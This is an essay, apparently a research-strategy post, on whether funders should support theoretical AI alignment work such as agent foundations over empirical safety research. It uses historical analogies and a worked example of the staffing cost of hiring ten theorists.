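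In the dispute about stealth aircraft, the defender of trial and error said that progress had depended mainly on materials that absorb radar. The commenter who had offered the example replied that materials reduce an aircraft's radar signature by a factor of about ten, while a calculated shape reduces it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The commenter relied on a recollection of what Denys Overholser, a scientist on the project, said in a book, and on a rough check against public figures. If the estimate is right, theory accounted for most of the reduction. But that theory described how radar waves reflect from surfaces, which engineers understood well and could test on models. Alignment theorists have to decide what to describe before they can calculate anything.

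Commenters also used rockets as an example on both sides. One said people understood rockets before they built them. Another answered that the British had burned Copenhagen in 1807 with about 300 rockets, long before the modern theory of spaceflight.

The most useful reply was that theory can help people get something right on the first attempt, even if they could eventually make it work without theory. Someone who doesn't know about germs may eventually discover that boiling a can preserves the food, but probably won't think of it on the first attempt. Inventors could fail and try again. Work on explosives continued after an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people. If one failure with a superintelligent system could kill everyone, getting it right the first time matters far more than it did for Nobel or for Nicolas Appert, the inventor of canning.

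This supports theory in the hard world, where faults stay hidden until it is too late to correct them, but in the easy world developers see the faults in time and Belrose's method works. A funder therefore can't use history to judge which kind of research is more productive without estimating how likely each world is. The examples do refute the strongest claims on both sides, since theory sometimes came first but almost never succeeded without measurements.

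They also compare ways of doing science, while how much theory displaces other safety work depends on what particular people are good at. A pure mathematician may be excellent at proving theorems and mediocre at running experiments. One commenter on *PSA* noted that researchers outside the main companies often can't use the largest models and are even less able to train them. A university theorist's realistic alternative may therefore be small experiments on public models, in which case other safety work loses less than optimists might assume.

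### The cost of hiring ten theorists

Suppose a new donor pays for ten theorists, so empirical work loses people but no money. Suppose also that there are 500 average empirical researchers, and that each of the ten theorists could do the empirical work of three of them. As in the earlier example, each doubling of empirical work adds ten percentage points to the chance of success in the easy world.

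| | Two of the ten would have done empirical work | Eight of the ten would have |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical work lost, in average researchers | 6 | 24 |
| Fall in easy-world success | 0.17 points | 0.68 points |
| Hard-world gain needed to make up for it, if the hard world has probability 0.3 | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |
| The same, if it has probability 0.1 | 1.5 points | 6.1 points |

At $400,000 a year each, ten theorists cost $15M over nearly four years. In the earlier example, a theory budget of that size raised the chance of success in the hard world by 13 percentage points if returns diminish and by 3.3 points if there is a threshold. A funder who puts the probability of the hard world at 0.3 should hire the ten in every case. An optimist who puts it at 0.1 should also hire them if returns diminish. But if there is a threshold, the optimist should hire them only if no more than about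 four of them would otherwise have done empirical work.

The answer also depends on how good the theorists would have been at empirical work. If the ten were only average at it, a hard-world gain of 2.1 points, rather than 6.1, would make up for losing eight of them, and even the optimist who believes in a threshold should hire them. The optimists' argument therefore holds only if the theorists would probably have done empirical work and would have been unusually good at it.

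Employers also replace people who leave. If average researchers from outside AI safety fill all eight vacancies, the gain needed falls from 6.1 points to 4.0, which is still more than the 3.3 points the small programme provides. Replacement helps least when the person who left had rare experience.

### Why the two complaints pull against each other

Agent foundations' total demand for staff is a weak reason for a funder to reject it. Critics who say theory is too small to matter and optimists who say it uses up too many people can't both be right about total staff. If all 21 people in the broad count, which includes Timaeus, moved to other technical safety work, the rest of the field would grow by 3.6%. To raise that field's output by 10%, each of them would have to do the work of nearly three average researchers. The eight people in the narrow count would add 1.3%.

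Theory can still take a large share of the people with a rare skill. Suppose only 30 people in AI safety could found and run a good research group, and ten of them run theory groups. Theory would then have a third of the field's potential founders but only a few per cent of its staff. Irving, Christiano and Kalai make this plausible, and it fits the shortage that Resolution describes. An optimist who objects to theory on these grounds should worry much more about who leads a new programme than about how many mathematicians it employs.

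The objection gets stronger as theory grows. The 40–80 people that Resolution wants by 2028 would equal 7–13% of the census total. The loss to empirical work should be smaller than that, because some of them already worked on theory at Timaeus or AISI and others will run experiments. But Resolution also wants excellent engineers to help automate research and apply theory, and empirical teams could employ them immediately. A small group of mathematicians can look for ideas without competing much for such staff. Critics of small budgets suspect that theory needs expensive engineering before it protects anyone. If they are right, a programme large enough to satisfy them will also take more of the people whom optimists want to keep in other safety work.

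A funder can reduce this conflict by recruiting from outside safety research. For example, most of the people Tsimerman's institute hopes to attract would otherwise have stayed in mathematics. The institute may still need a few experienced safety researchers to explain which problems matter, which would leave them less time for other safety work.
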